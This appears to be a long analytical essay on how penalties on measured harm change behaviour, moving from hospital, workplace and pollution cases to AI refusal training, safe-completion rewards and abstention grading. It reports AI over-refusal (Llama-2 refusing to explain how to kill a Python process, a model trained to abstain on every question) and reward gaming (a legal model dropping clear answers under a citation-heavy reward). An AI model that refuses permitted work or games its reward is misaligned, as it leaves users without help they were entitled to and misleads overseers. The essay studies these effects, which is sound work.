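In *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, Gupta (2021) estimates that hospitals' responses to the penalty account for two thirds of the fall in readmissions over the period. Better quality explains about half of the fall, and the rest comes from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admit. Deaths after heart attacks also fell. An earlier version of the paper found that hospitals admitted fewer of the returning patients who could trigger a penalty, but not fewer of those who couldn't, which suggests that the penalty caused the selectiveness. It also reports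 suggestive evidence that the change in admissions harmed the patients it affected.

How quality improved is less clear. Gupta separates a patient's decision to come back from the hospital's decision to admit, so the half attributed to quality seems to be based on fewer patients coming back, whatever the reason. The appendix reports changes in treatment mainly for heart attacks. Doctors used more supplies, imaging and angioplasty (a procedure that opens blocked arteries), and hospitals appear to have followed recommended practice more closely. Pneumonia patients received somewhat less intensive care, though adherence to recommended practice seems to have improved. Adherence got worse for heart failure. Hospitals did not keep patients longer, and patients did not see their primary care doctors more often in the first week at home. Gupta concludes that any consistent improvement must have happened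 in ways that insurance claims don't capture, such as better discharge planning.

In *The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions*, Gupta, David and Kim studied a large firm that provides nursing and other care at home. The firm gave more care to heart patients from hospitals at greater risk of a penalty, but the extra care does not appear to have reduced readmissions.

Ody and colleagues (2019), whose work Ziedan and Kaestner describe, found that a change in the electronic coding of patients' other illnesses explains much of the decline in the risk-adjusted readmission rate after 2011. If a hospital that readmits 20 patients in 100 starts listing more illnesses per patient on its claims, its patients look sicker, and a fixed formula may expect 21 readmissions instead of 20. The adjusted rate then falls by about 5 percent, although the same patients received the same care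 and the same number came back. This need not save any hospital money, because if all hospitals list more illnesses, the average moves with them and the excess ratios stay the same. But anyone who judged the programme by the national trend would have credited it with a decline that came from coding rather than better care.

### Did the penalty cause the fall?

Ziedan and Kaestner doubt that Medicare's readmission penalty did much. Most evaluations compare penalised hospitals with unpenalised ones and assume that both groups would have followed the same trend without the programme. Ziedan and Kaestner show that the two groups were already diverging from 2008, before Congress passed the law. Readmissions were also falling for conditions that the programme did not cover.

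Gupta's method is more careful but relies on a similar assumption. It uses readmission rates from 2006–07 to predict which hospitals would face a penalty, then compares outcomes at hospitals with high and low predicted risk. When Ziedan and Kaestner repeated the analysis year by year, they found that readmissions in the two groups were already following different trends before 2012 for heart attacks and heart failure. The method held up only for pneumonia. Gupta's most encouraging result, the fall in deaths, was for heart attacks, where the method failed this check, although the check used readmissions and not deaths.

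They also find the estimates too large to believe. Their version of Gupta's analysis implies that a penalty cut heart-attack readmissions by 22 percent. Estimates of the share of readmissions that better care could prevent include 27 percent and MedPAC's 11 percent. Even at 27 percent, hospitals would have had to prevent four fifths of preventable readmissions. Yet one review they quote found that only 5 of 16 randomised trials of ways to reduce readmissions had succeeded. This is a good argument against attributing the whole fall to better care. It is much weaker against Gupta's own account, in which about half of the fall came from hospitals not admitting people, because a hospital can turn a patient away whether or not better care would have prevented the return.

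Under the penalty formula, a hospital that is certain to pay still saves money with each readmission it prevents, as long as it stays below the cap. This makes another of Ziedan and Kaestner's arguments weaker. More than half of hospitals paid a penalty in every one of the first five years, and they infer that most hospitals have little reason to change because they already know whether they will pay. That would follow if the penalty were a fixed fine.

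Their own test uses the bend in the penalty schedule. The penalty is zero up to a ratio of 1 and rises from there, so if it reduces readmissions, a graph of later readmissions against the ratio should also bend at 1. They found little effect. The test has the advantage of not assuming equal trends, but it compares hospitals by the penalties they have already incurred, while hospitals decide whether to improve based on future penalties. A hospital with a ratio of 0.99 could easily exceed 1 next time, so it has almost as much reason to improve as one at 1.01. The incentive then grows gradually on both sides of 1, and the graph might hardly bend even if many hospitals were responding.

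Based on these studies, the penalty probably changed some hospitals' behaviour, including which patients they admitted. It is still unclear how much care improved.

### The dispute over deaths

A study from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, reported in Infection Control Today, linked the programme to a significant increase in deaths after discharge among patients with heart failure and pneumonia. The researchers used more than 8 million Medicare hospitalisations from 2005 to 2015. According to an account on the medical information site NATAP, heart-failure deaths were already rising before the programme and rose faster after it began. One possible explanation given there is that the penalties pushed some doctors to avoid readmitting patients who needed it, which fits Gupta's finding on selective admission.

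However, a study of elderly Medicare patients, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Mortality, Medical Coding and the (Purported) Drop in Hospital Readmission Rates* (2019), found "no evidence for an increase in in-hospital or postdischarge mortality" when the government announced the programme or when it took effect. The earlier version of Gupta's paper associates the programme with a 3 percent reduction in deaths within thirty days.

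Both opposing studies look for a change in the trend in deaths around the same two dates. When deaths are already rising, the result depends on how the researchers extend the old trend and whether later patients were as sick as earlier ones. Neither study can easily rule out the effect of some other change at the same time. Gupta's comparison between hospitals avoids some of these problems but has the weakness that Ziedan and Kaestner identified. Both sides may be partly right, because the evidence of harm is for heart failure and pneumonia, while Gupta's clearest evidence of benefit is for heart attacks. A regulator who saw only the readmission rate could not have detected any of these changes in deaths.

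### A penalty on the worst quarter

Medicare's Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program covers harms such as infections after surgery. Each year Medicare scores about 3,300 hospitals and withholds 1 percent of payments from the worst-scoring quarter. KFF Health News reports that Medicare must do this even if those hospitals had fewer mishaps than the year before. If every hospital halved its infections, a quarter would still be penalized. Every hospital in the worst quarter loses the same percentage, so the program also has the usual weaknesses of a threshold.

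Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS penalties not lowering hospital-acquired condition rates, study finds* describes an evaluation in The BMJ that covered 15.4 million Medicare patients at 3,238 hospitals between July 2014 and November 2016. It included 708 of the 724 hospitals that Medicare penalised in the first year. Penalised hospitals had 2.72 of the targeted conditions per 1,000 hospital episodes, compared with 2.06 at the others. This gap doesn't measure the penalty's effect, because Medicare had picked the penalised hospitals for their bad scores. The researchers therefore compared hospitals just inside the worst quarter with those just outside it, which should closely resemble them. Mathias (2019) reports in *CMS penalty program not linked to hospital safety improvements* that they found no significant change in hospital-acquired conditions, readmissions or deaths after a penalty.

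This is good evidence that paying the penalty did not make hospitals safer, but weaker evidence about whether the threat of paying did. Hospitals just either side of the penalty cutoff have nearly the same reason to stay out of the worst quarter next year, so if the threat made both improve equally, comparing them would not reveal its effect. Amy Boutwell, a quality-improvement consultant, told KFF Health News that she had seen improvement "with my own eyes" and that hospitals wanted to get out of the penalty zone. But we can't tell from her impression how much of the improvement was due to the penalty.

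Random variation in the measured rates is a further problem. The hospitals in the BMJ study had an average of about 4,800 episodes each. By the approximation used earlier, a regulator would need about 86,000 episodes from each of two hospitals to distinguish a rate of 2.72 per 1,000 from one of 2.06. At the rate these hospitals recorded episodes, that would take more than 40 years. Medicare's score also draws on other data, so this calculation somewhat exaggerates the difficulty. ASHE, an organisation for health care engineers, describes a study by the American Hospital Association and a consultancy that compares the penalty to "a game of chance" for many hospitals. The association represents the hospitals that pay the penalty, but the calculation above supports the comparison for hospitals near the penalty cutoff.

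### Workplace accidents

Employers have tied similar penalties to workplace accidents. Under one contract, managers paid a penalty linked to the medical costs of workers' compensation claims. Accidents and total losses fell, but the average reported loss rose because managers left small losses out of their reports, which let them avoid about 40 percent of the penalty.

Leaving out small claims can raise the average cost per claim even if accidents aren't getting worse. Suppose a site has 80 minor injuries that cost $500 each and 20 serious ones that cost $10,000 each. The average is $2,400 if all the injuries are counted and $10,000 if the minor ones are left out.

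| What the manager does | Reported claims | Total reported cost | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 100 | $240,000 | $2,400 |
| Leaves out half of the minor injuries | 60 | $220,000 | $3,667 |
| Prevents a tenth of all injuries | 90 | $216,000 | $2,400 |

Hiding minor injuries reduces the number of claims by 40 percent but the total cost by only 8 percent, while prevention reduces both by the same proportion. Comparing the number and the cost can therefore help an employer tell prevention from hiding. If total costs fall by more than the small claims could account for, somebody has prevented serious injuries or made them cheaper to treat.

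The evasion weakened the incentive without removing it. If managers escape 40 percent of the penalty on average, preventing a typical accident saves them about 60 percent of what the contract intends. The incentive probably weakened more for minor injuries than for serious ones. A manager who can leave a cut finger unreported has little financial reason to prevent it, but a crushed hand is much harder to hide.

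Economic theory suggests that an employer who knows about both problems would set the penalty in steps, check reports of small losses at random, and spend more on reliable audits of large losses, where the temptation is to exaggerate the loss after the accident. Random checks reduce missing reports but do not eliminate them.

### Factory pollution in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a regulator makes reporting more accurate without changing the penalty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

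*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. About half of the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund. Plants under the old system paid their auditors an average of about $480, less than an honest audit cost, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements. Under the new system, independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

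Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys. When the engineers measured the same plants, 59 percent were over it. Auditors put 73 percent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found only 19 percent there. Inventing a reading costs less than taking one, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that readings just under the limit draw less attention than very clean ones would.

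Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest people. The new system introduced random assignment, higher pay and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began a year later, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

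Plants under the new system then polluted less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations when the researchers measured emissions themselves about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

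The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The regulator was far more likely to use its harshest responses, a closure notice or an order to cut off the plant's electricity, when readings were extreme. A reading up to 1.5 times the limit led to one of these in less than 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent for a reading more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, unlike a very dirty one.

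About 30 percent of plants also submitted no audit in a given year, even though the regulator could legally close them for it. The researchers found a smaller effect on emissions among only the plants that had filed reports, and they suspect that the dirtiest plants were the least likely to file under the old system.

*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in Surat that changed the penalty by creating a market for particle emissions, which ran between September 2019 and April 2021. The regulator required 318 large coal-burning plants to install monitors that measure emissions continuously, and the researchers randomly assigned 162 of the plants to the market. These plants needed permits for the total weight of particles they emitted, and they could buy permits or sell unused ones. A plant that had too few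 permits at the end of a period paid a fine based on the size of the shortfall. The other plants had the same monitors but stayed under the old limits.

Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the others and held enough permits 99 percent of the time. Before the experiment, plants had met the old limits 66 percent of the time. Since both groups had monitors, better measurement alone can't explain the difference. In the market every kilogram had a price, so even a fairly clean plant could earn money by becoming cleaner and selling its permits. But the market changed the strictness of the rules as well as the form of the penalty. Its total limit turned out to be stricter than the old rules, and the regulator tightened it further after seeing how cheaply plants could comply. The estimated reduction is also somewhat uncertain because it depends on what one assumes about emissions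 while a monitor was not transmitting.

### England's four-hour target

In 2004 the English health service began to require emergency departments to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent of patients within four hours of arrival, a figure it later lowered to 95 percent. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, managers whose hospitals did badly risked losing their jobs. The measured harm rate is the share of patients who wait more than four hours. It is a crude proxy for good emergency care, because a patient whom doctors cured in three hours counts the same as one they moved to a ward at three hours and 59 minutes just to meet the target.

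Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied the pile-up of patients whose visits ended just before the four-hour mark. Departures would have no obvious reason to cluster there without a target, so researchers can estimate the target's effect by comparing the actual pattern with a smooth one. They found that the target shortened affected patients' visits by 21 minutes. Doctors also ordered more treatment and admitted more people, some of whom they would presumably have sent home with more time to decide. Critics of targets expect such distortions, yet deaths among affected patients fell by 14 percent.

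The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, estimates that this meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. It puts the cost at roughly £20,000 to £30,000 for each year of healthy life gained, a price the health service routinely accepts for new treatments. The target therefore appears to have been worth the money, even though the extra admissions were expensive.

The admissions, rather than the shorter waits, might have saved the lives. To find out, the researchers compared patients of different severity and hospitals with different levels of crowding. Deaths fell more where waits fell more, but not where admissions rose more. In a VoxEU article, they say this comparison is not causal, but they consider it strong evidence that shorter waits reduced deaths.

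Evidence from other countries partly supports this. The Health Research Council of New Zealand, which funded research on that country's six-hour target, reports that the target was associated with hundreds fewer deaths. According to Open Forum, an Australian study of 16 hospitals found that a four-hour rule reduced overcrowding, but the study could not establish whether the rule reduced deaths.

### How the cases fit the conditions

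The Gujarat audits come closest to a direct test of the incentive formula, F × s × |h′|. The reform raised s, the share of harm recorded, without raising the fine F, and emissions fell. They fell mainly where the penalty rose steeply, which supports the other condition, that the penalty schedule must slope at the polluter's current level of emissions. The later market also fits, because every plant faced a price per kilogram, but the stricter limit makes it harder to tell how much the slope contributed.

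Under the accident contract, managers hid a good deal of harm but still prevented accidents. This contradicts the stronger claim that an agent who can hide harm has no reason to prevent it. The model predicts this result when agents hide a moderate share of the harm and are still penalized for the rest. The result is weak evidence about whether a larger penalty would have worked better, because that depends on how much more the managers would have hidden.

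The evidence on readmissions supports the prediction that a charge per harm leads to both some improvement in quality and some substitute action. Turning away returning patients lowers the share s, as turning away risky patients did for the clinic. Ratios rose among hospitals with no money at stake, which, allowing for how the ratio is constructed, is consistent with hospitals below the average having no financial reason to improve further.

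The results of penalizing the worst quarter of hospitals fit the predictions about thresholds and noise, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that hospitals did not know how to prevent more of these harms at a reasonable cost. An evaluation at the cutoff can't distinguish between the two explanations.

England's target only partly fits the theory. It set a four-hour limit on each patient's wait and required hospitals to meet that limit for 95 or 98 percent of patients. As the theory predicts, doctors made many of their decisions just before the four hours were up. Under the theory, a threshold can still work, because a hospital close to it has a strong incentive to meet it, but the rush to beat the measure is wasted effort. In England, much of that effort seems to have helped patients, probably because long waits are themselves dangerous. Shortening a wait to meet the target also removes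 a cause of harm, whereas deleting an infection from a hospital's records does nothing for the infected patient.

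## What do AI models learn when training penalises harmful or wrong outputs?

An AI model that declines a request does no harm with its answer, but it also gives no help. Let a be the share of requests a model declines, and g the share of its answers that are harmful. Its harm rate per request is then

h = (1 − a) × g

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests and 5 percent of its answers are harmful. If a developer penalises the measured harm rate (h), training can lower it through better answers, which reduce the share of answers that are harmful (g), or through more refusals, which raise the share of requests refused (a).

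| What changes | Declined | Harmful answers | Sound answers | Harm per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| The answers improve | 0 | 25 | 975 | 2.5% |
| The model declines half of all requests at random | 500 | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| The model declines the 100 riskiest requests, which cause half the harm | 100 | 25 | 875 | 2.8% |

Each of the last three rows halves the harm. Some of the refusals in the final row may be right, because some requests have no safe answer, but 75 of those 100 people would have received a sound answer. Declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is known as *over-refusal*. For example, Llama-2, an older model from Meta, refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. A model's quality therefore depends on how well it chooses which requests to answer and how sound its answers are.

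The share 1 − a has the same role as the clinic's recorded share s. The clinic had to pay to hide harm, but a model loses nothing by declining to answer unless the developer also rewards useful answers.

### How refusal training works

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train models such as o3. *Refusal training* divides requests into safe ones, which the model should comply with fully, and unsafe ones, which it should refuse. The developer first shows a model the written safety policy and a request, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The developer then trains the model on the remaining examples with the policy removed, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing in the right cases.

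The weakness is that the model decides whether to answer based on how harmful the request sounds. o3 answered in full when asked for the electrical details of igniting a firework charge from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same request. A model trained this way can refuse harmless requests and still answer dangerous ones.

Over-refusal can arise even when every example in the training data has the correct label. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain this through *gradients*, which give the direction in which each example pushes the model's weights. For a harmless request x, let

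m = log P(refusal given x) − log P(helpful answer given x)

so that a higher m means a stronger leaning towards refusal. A small training step of size η on harmful requests changes m by about

η × (g_R − g_H) · g_harm

Here g_harm is the average gradient from harmful requests, and g_R and g_H are the gradients for refusing and helping with request x. The dot product is larger when two gradients point in more similar directions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, g_harm was more similar to g_R than to g_H for harmless requests that looked risky, so learning to refuse harmful requests tended to raise m for these harmless ones too.

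Chen and colleagues keep the updates from harmful requests because the model needs them to learn proper refusals. For harmless requests that look harmful, they remove the part of the update that lies along the main directions of g_harm. They also train the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. Their method improved over-refusal scores by up to 14 percent and safety scores by up to 1.2 percent compared with the next-best method.

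### Safe-completion training

OpenAI changed the reward itself in August 2025. In the *safe-completion training* that it used for GPT-5, one grader scores a response's safety s from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness h_u from 0 to 1. The reward is their product,

r = h_u × s

A response can score points for helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safer alternatives. The scores below are invented to show how the formula treats different responses to a risky request.

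| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer with a borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General answer without the dangerous detail | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A plain penalty on harm would give the last three responses the same score. Here, a bare refusal scores only slightly higher than a dangerous answer, so the model can't get a good score just by refusing.

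Rewarding the general answer also reduces the incentive to give dangerous answers. Suppose a full answer has a probability p of being a serious violation and is otherwise perfectly safe. Its expected reward is 0.9 × (1 − p). On average, it scores better than a bare refusal until p reaches 89 percent, but better than the general answer only until p reaches 33 percent. A 33 percent risk is still large on a dangerous subject, and it remains because the reward can't fall below zero however harmful the answer is.

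Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on *dual-use* requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Among safe responses, it was slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use requests, and its helpfulness score on malicious requests was more than one point higher on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and general safety advice scores 2, so much of the gain on malicious requests could come from more informative refusals.

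The automatic graders may have been biased towards the new method, because they applied OpenAI's own content policy, part of which OpenAI had rewritten to suit that method. But OpenAI also recruited outside reviewers, who did not see the policy, to compare the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion responses as safe, against 87 percent of the refusal-trained ones. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained response more helpful in 30 percent, with the rest tied. Clearly unsafe responses were a third less common with safe-completion training.

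This is good evidence that quality rose, since the model gave more help without doing more harm. The one exception was that the new version broke the policy slightly more often on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

The failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders judged 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe responses to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. These two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the method. A count of policy violations would not show this improvement, because it weights mild and severe failures equally.

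### Is there a fixed trade-off between refusals and harm?

Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses any that score above a cutoff c. Scores for harmless requests are normally distributed around 0, and scores for harmful ones around d, both with a standard deviation of 1. The larger d is, the better the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Separation d | Cutoff c | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
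|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

For a given d, moving the cutoff reduces one type of error but increases the other, while better separation (a higher d) reduces both. A developer can always satisfy a penalty on harmful answers alone by lowering the cutoff, so the penalty does not guarantee that d will rise.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. They collected over 7 million responses and used two of the tested models as judges. On OR-Bench, a test built largely from harmless prompts that look risky, the two rates were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.032).

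| Model | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did better than Llama-3-8B on both measures despite being about the same size. This rules out a single trade-off that applies to every model. It also means that developers can't assume a model with a high refusal rate is safe.

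Al Hasan and Biswas call over-refusal and harmful compliance "effectively orthogonal", which is too strong. The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, their published figures give a correlation of about −0.40, although with only 20 models a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The judges also disagreed about what counts as harmful, and this kind of noise tends to hide any real relation. Their estimates of over-refusal correlated at 0.990 across models and benchmarks, but their estimates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356.

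Even a true correlation of zero between the two error rates across models would not show that one model can refuse less without answering more harmful requests. Models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones (d) and in how readily they refuse (c). Differences in d make the two error rates move together, while differences in c make them move in opposite directions, so the two effects can cancel. The trade-off remains for any model whose d stays the same.

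### Different rewards for reasoning and answers

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to improve this ability by changing how a model reasons before it answers. In several open models, they found that the reasoning rarely included a harmful interpretation of a request, and that when it did, the answer was more likely to be harmful. A model that avoids such interpretations may refuse anything that looks suspicious.

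Their method therefore uses competing rewards. On harmful requests, it gives the reasoning more reward for exploring unsafe interpretations, up to a cap, and the final answer more reward for being safe. On harmless requests, it rewards the model for being helpful.

How the rewards are assigned matters a good deal. When Kim and Kumar added the reward for the reasoning to the reward for the answer and applied the total to the whole output, the reasoning became steadily more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to ordinary tasks and made the answers less helpful. Training was stable once they applied each reward only to its own part of the output.

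The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety under attack and willingness to answer harmless but suspicious-looking requests. Training with a reward for the answer alone gave 0.892, and applying the summed reward to the whole output gave 0.910. The combined measure is the quadratic mean of the two rates, so a model can score fairly high by doing well on only one of them. A model that refused everything would score 0.71. The scores suggest that quality rose, but they come from one small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method also produces harmful reasoning on purpose, so a developer would have to consider who can read it.

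### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A developer can also penalise answers for being wrong. Language models sometimes *hallucinate*, or produce plausible falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this partly to *pretraining*, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern the model could learn. If 20 percent of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of all such facts.

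Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and none by abstaining, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

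Their remedy is to take k points off for each wrong answer and state the rule in the question. Answering is then worth

p − k(1 − p)

on average, and abstaining is still worth zero. Answering is better when p(1 + k) > k, or

p > k / (1 + k)

To make t the confidence above which the model should answer, the developer sets k/(1 + k) = t, which gives

k = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50 percent needs a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent needs 3 points and 90 percent needs 9. (The paper gives 2 points for 75 percent, but its own formula gives 3.)

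Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has a 95 percent chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 40 percent chance on each of the other 40.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 73 | 27 | 0 | 73 | −8 |
| Abstains on the 40 hard questions | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

Abstaining makes the model's answers more trustworthy, even though it adds nothing to what the model knows. Now 3 of its 60 answers are wrong, compared with 27 of 100 before. So abstention can be an improvement when the model skips questions it would be likely to get wrong.

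The penalty also removes the incentive to improve on questions where the model's chance of being right is below the threshold, because the best score there is zero whatever that chance is. If the model in the example learned enough to raise its chance on the hard questions from 40 to 70 percent, it would gain nothing under the 3-point penalty, but 12 points under right-or-wrong grading. Above the threshold, each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth four times as much as it is without a penalty. A larger penalty therefore strengthens the incentive on questions the model is already likely to get right and removes it on a wider range of hard ones. Varying the threshold across questions would keep some reward for improvement at every level of accuracy.

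Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks, because a few extra hallucination tests will have little effect while the best-known leaderboards reward guessing. They also want each test to state the threshold openly, because otherwise a model suited to a lenient test will answer too often on a strict one.

Models may already have some of the information they need to abstain well. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they began to respond. It compared each model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. The tendency to answer, relative to abstaining, was usually weaker for unanswerable questions, but on average the models still leaned towards answering 27 percent of them.

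Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate program on the activity of the model components that most affected the choice to answer or abstain. The program's choices were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own leanings, and it wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. In the terms used for refusals, this raises d rather than moving c, so the decisions improved without any change to the underlying models.

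### When silence pays best

A reward can also favour abstention too much. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned an amount r that they varied. Answering is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it beats abstaining when

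p > (1 + r) / 2

| Reward r for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At the highest reward, Granite stopped answering altogether. Its hallucination rate was zero, and so was its usefulness.

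The formula explains why the two models responded differently. Before training, Granite got about 47 percent of the questions right when it had to answer them all, so its average reward for answering was −0.06. If it couldn't predict which answers would be right, its best policy was to abstain every time, at r = 0.3 and even at r = 0. Qwen started at 67.5 percent, so its average reward for answering was 0.35, slightly more than the 0.3 for abstaining. The same reward can therefore make a weak model abstain while a stronger one keeps answering.

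A model that has learned to answer only "I don't know" may also be unable to recover. The training method samples eight responses to each question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. If all eight are "I don't know", they all receive the same reward, so training gives the model no incentive to improve.

Training Qwen at r = 0.3 had mixed results. Before this training, but with the option to abstain, it got 65 percent of questions right and 27 percent wrong. Afterwards it answered about 34 fewer questions in every hundred, losing as many right answers as wrong ones (about 17 of each). Abstaining at random would have removed 24 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so Qwen had become somewhat selective. The share of its answers that were right rose from 71 to 82 percent. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

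Answer quality rose most clearly on mathematics problems, where the training failed to teach Granite to abstain. The model almost never said "I don't know" on these problems, so there were hardly any abstentions to reinforce. After training with r = −0.25, it never abstained, but its right answers rose from 46 to 66 percent and its wrong answers fell from 54 to 34 percent. For another version, Jha and colleagues first taught the model to abstain by giving it "I don't know" as the correct response to a random 30 percent of training questions. With r = −0.5, that version got only 35 percent right and 26 percent wrong, which is 8 fewer wrong answers per hundred than the version that never abstained, but 31 fewer right ones. The reward for right answers may have contributed more to the improvement than the penalty for wrong ones, but the result fits the theory, because quality rose most where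 the model had no easy alternative to improving its answers.

A falling error rate can mislead even without a penalty. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for making legal answers long and full of citations and legal jargon. The model stopped giving a clear yes or no to most questions. The share of questions it got right fell from 50 to 7 percent, while the share it got wrong fell from 40 to about 4 percent. A developer who tracked only wrong answers would have thought the model had greatly improved. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, so the model may have run out of room before reaching its answer.

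### Agents that must vouch for their work

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated the decision about whether software written by AI agents is good enough to deliver. One language model tried to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests for checking each fix. A second model played an employee who could accept the work or ask for changes. Neither model could see the final test results, so the researchers could compare what the employee accepted with what worked.

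The basic instructions told the employee to get a correct result at the lowest cost. Another version told it to accept work only after checking it, and warned of a large fine for approving a faulty repair. Both models also kept written notes on what had worked and revised them over several rounds.

| Share of all attempts | No fine | Checking and a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Repair was correct, whether accepted or not | 63.0% | 57.9% |
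| Employee accepted the repair | 52.0% | 15.3% |
| Accepted and correct | 36.5% | 12.4% |
| Accepted and defective | 15.5% | 2.9% |

With the fine, defective deliveries fell by four fifths, but correct deliveries fell by two thirds. The agent's repairs succeeded slightly less often than without the fine, although the two groups of repairs did not cover exactly the same attempts.

The quality of the repairs stayed about the same, but the employee got slightly better at choosing which ones to accept. Without the fine, 30 percent of accepted repairs were defective, compared with 19 percent with it. If the employee had accepted the same smaller number of repairs but chosen them at random, defective deliveries would have fallen from 15.5 to 4.6 percent. So about 11 points of the 12.6-point fall in the measured harm rate came from accepting fewer repairs, and fewer than 2 came from choosing better.

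The employee in this experiment was a language model whose instructions mentioned a fine, but no one actually paid one. The same instructions also told the model to check the work, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the threat from that of the order to check. Xu and colleagues also varied the size of the stated fine. Defective deliveries did not fall steadily as the fine rose, but the matched comparison was probably too small to reveal a pattern, since every acceptance and defect rate in it is a multiple of 10 percent.

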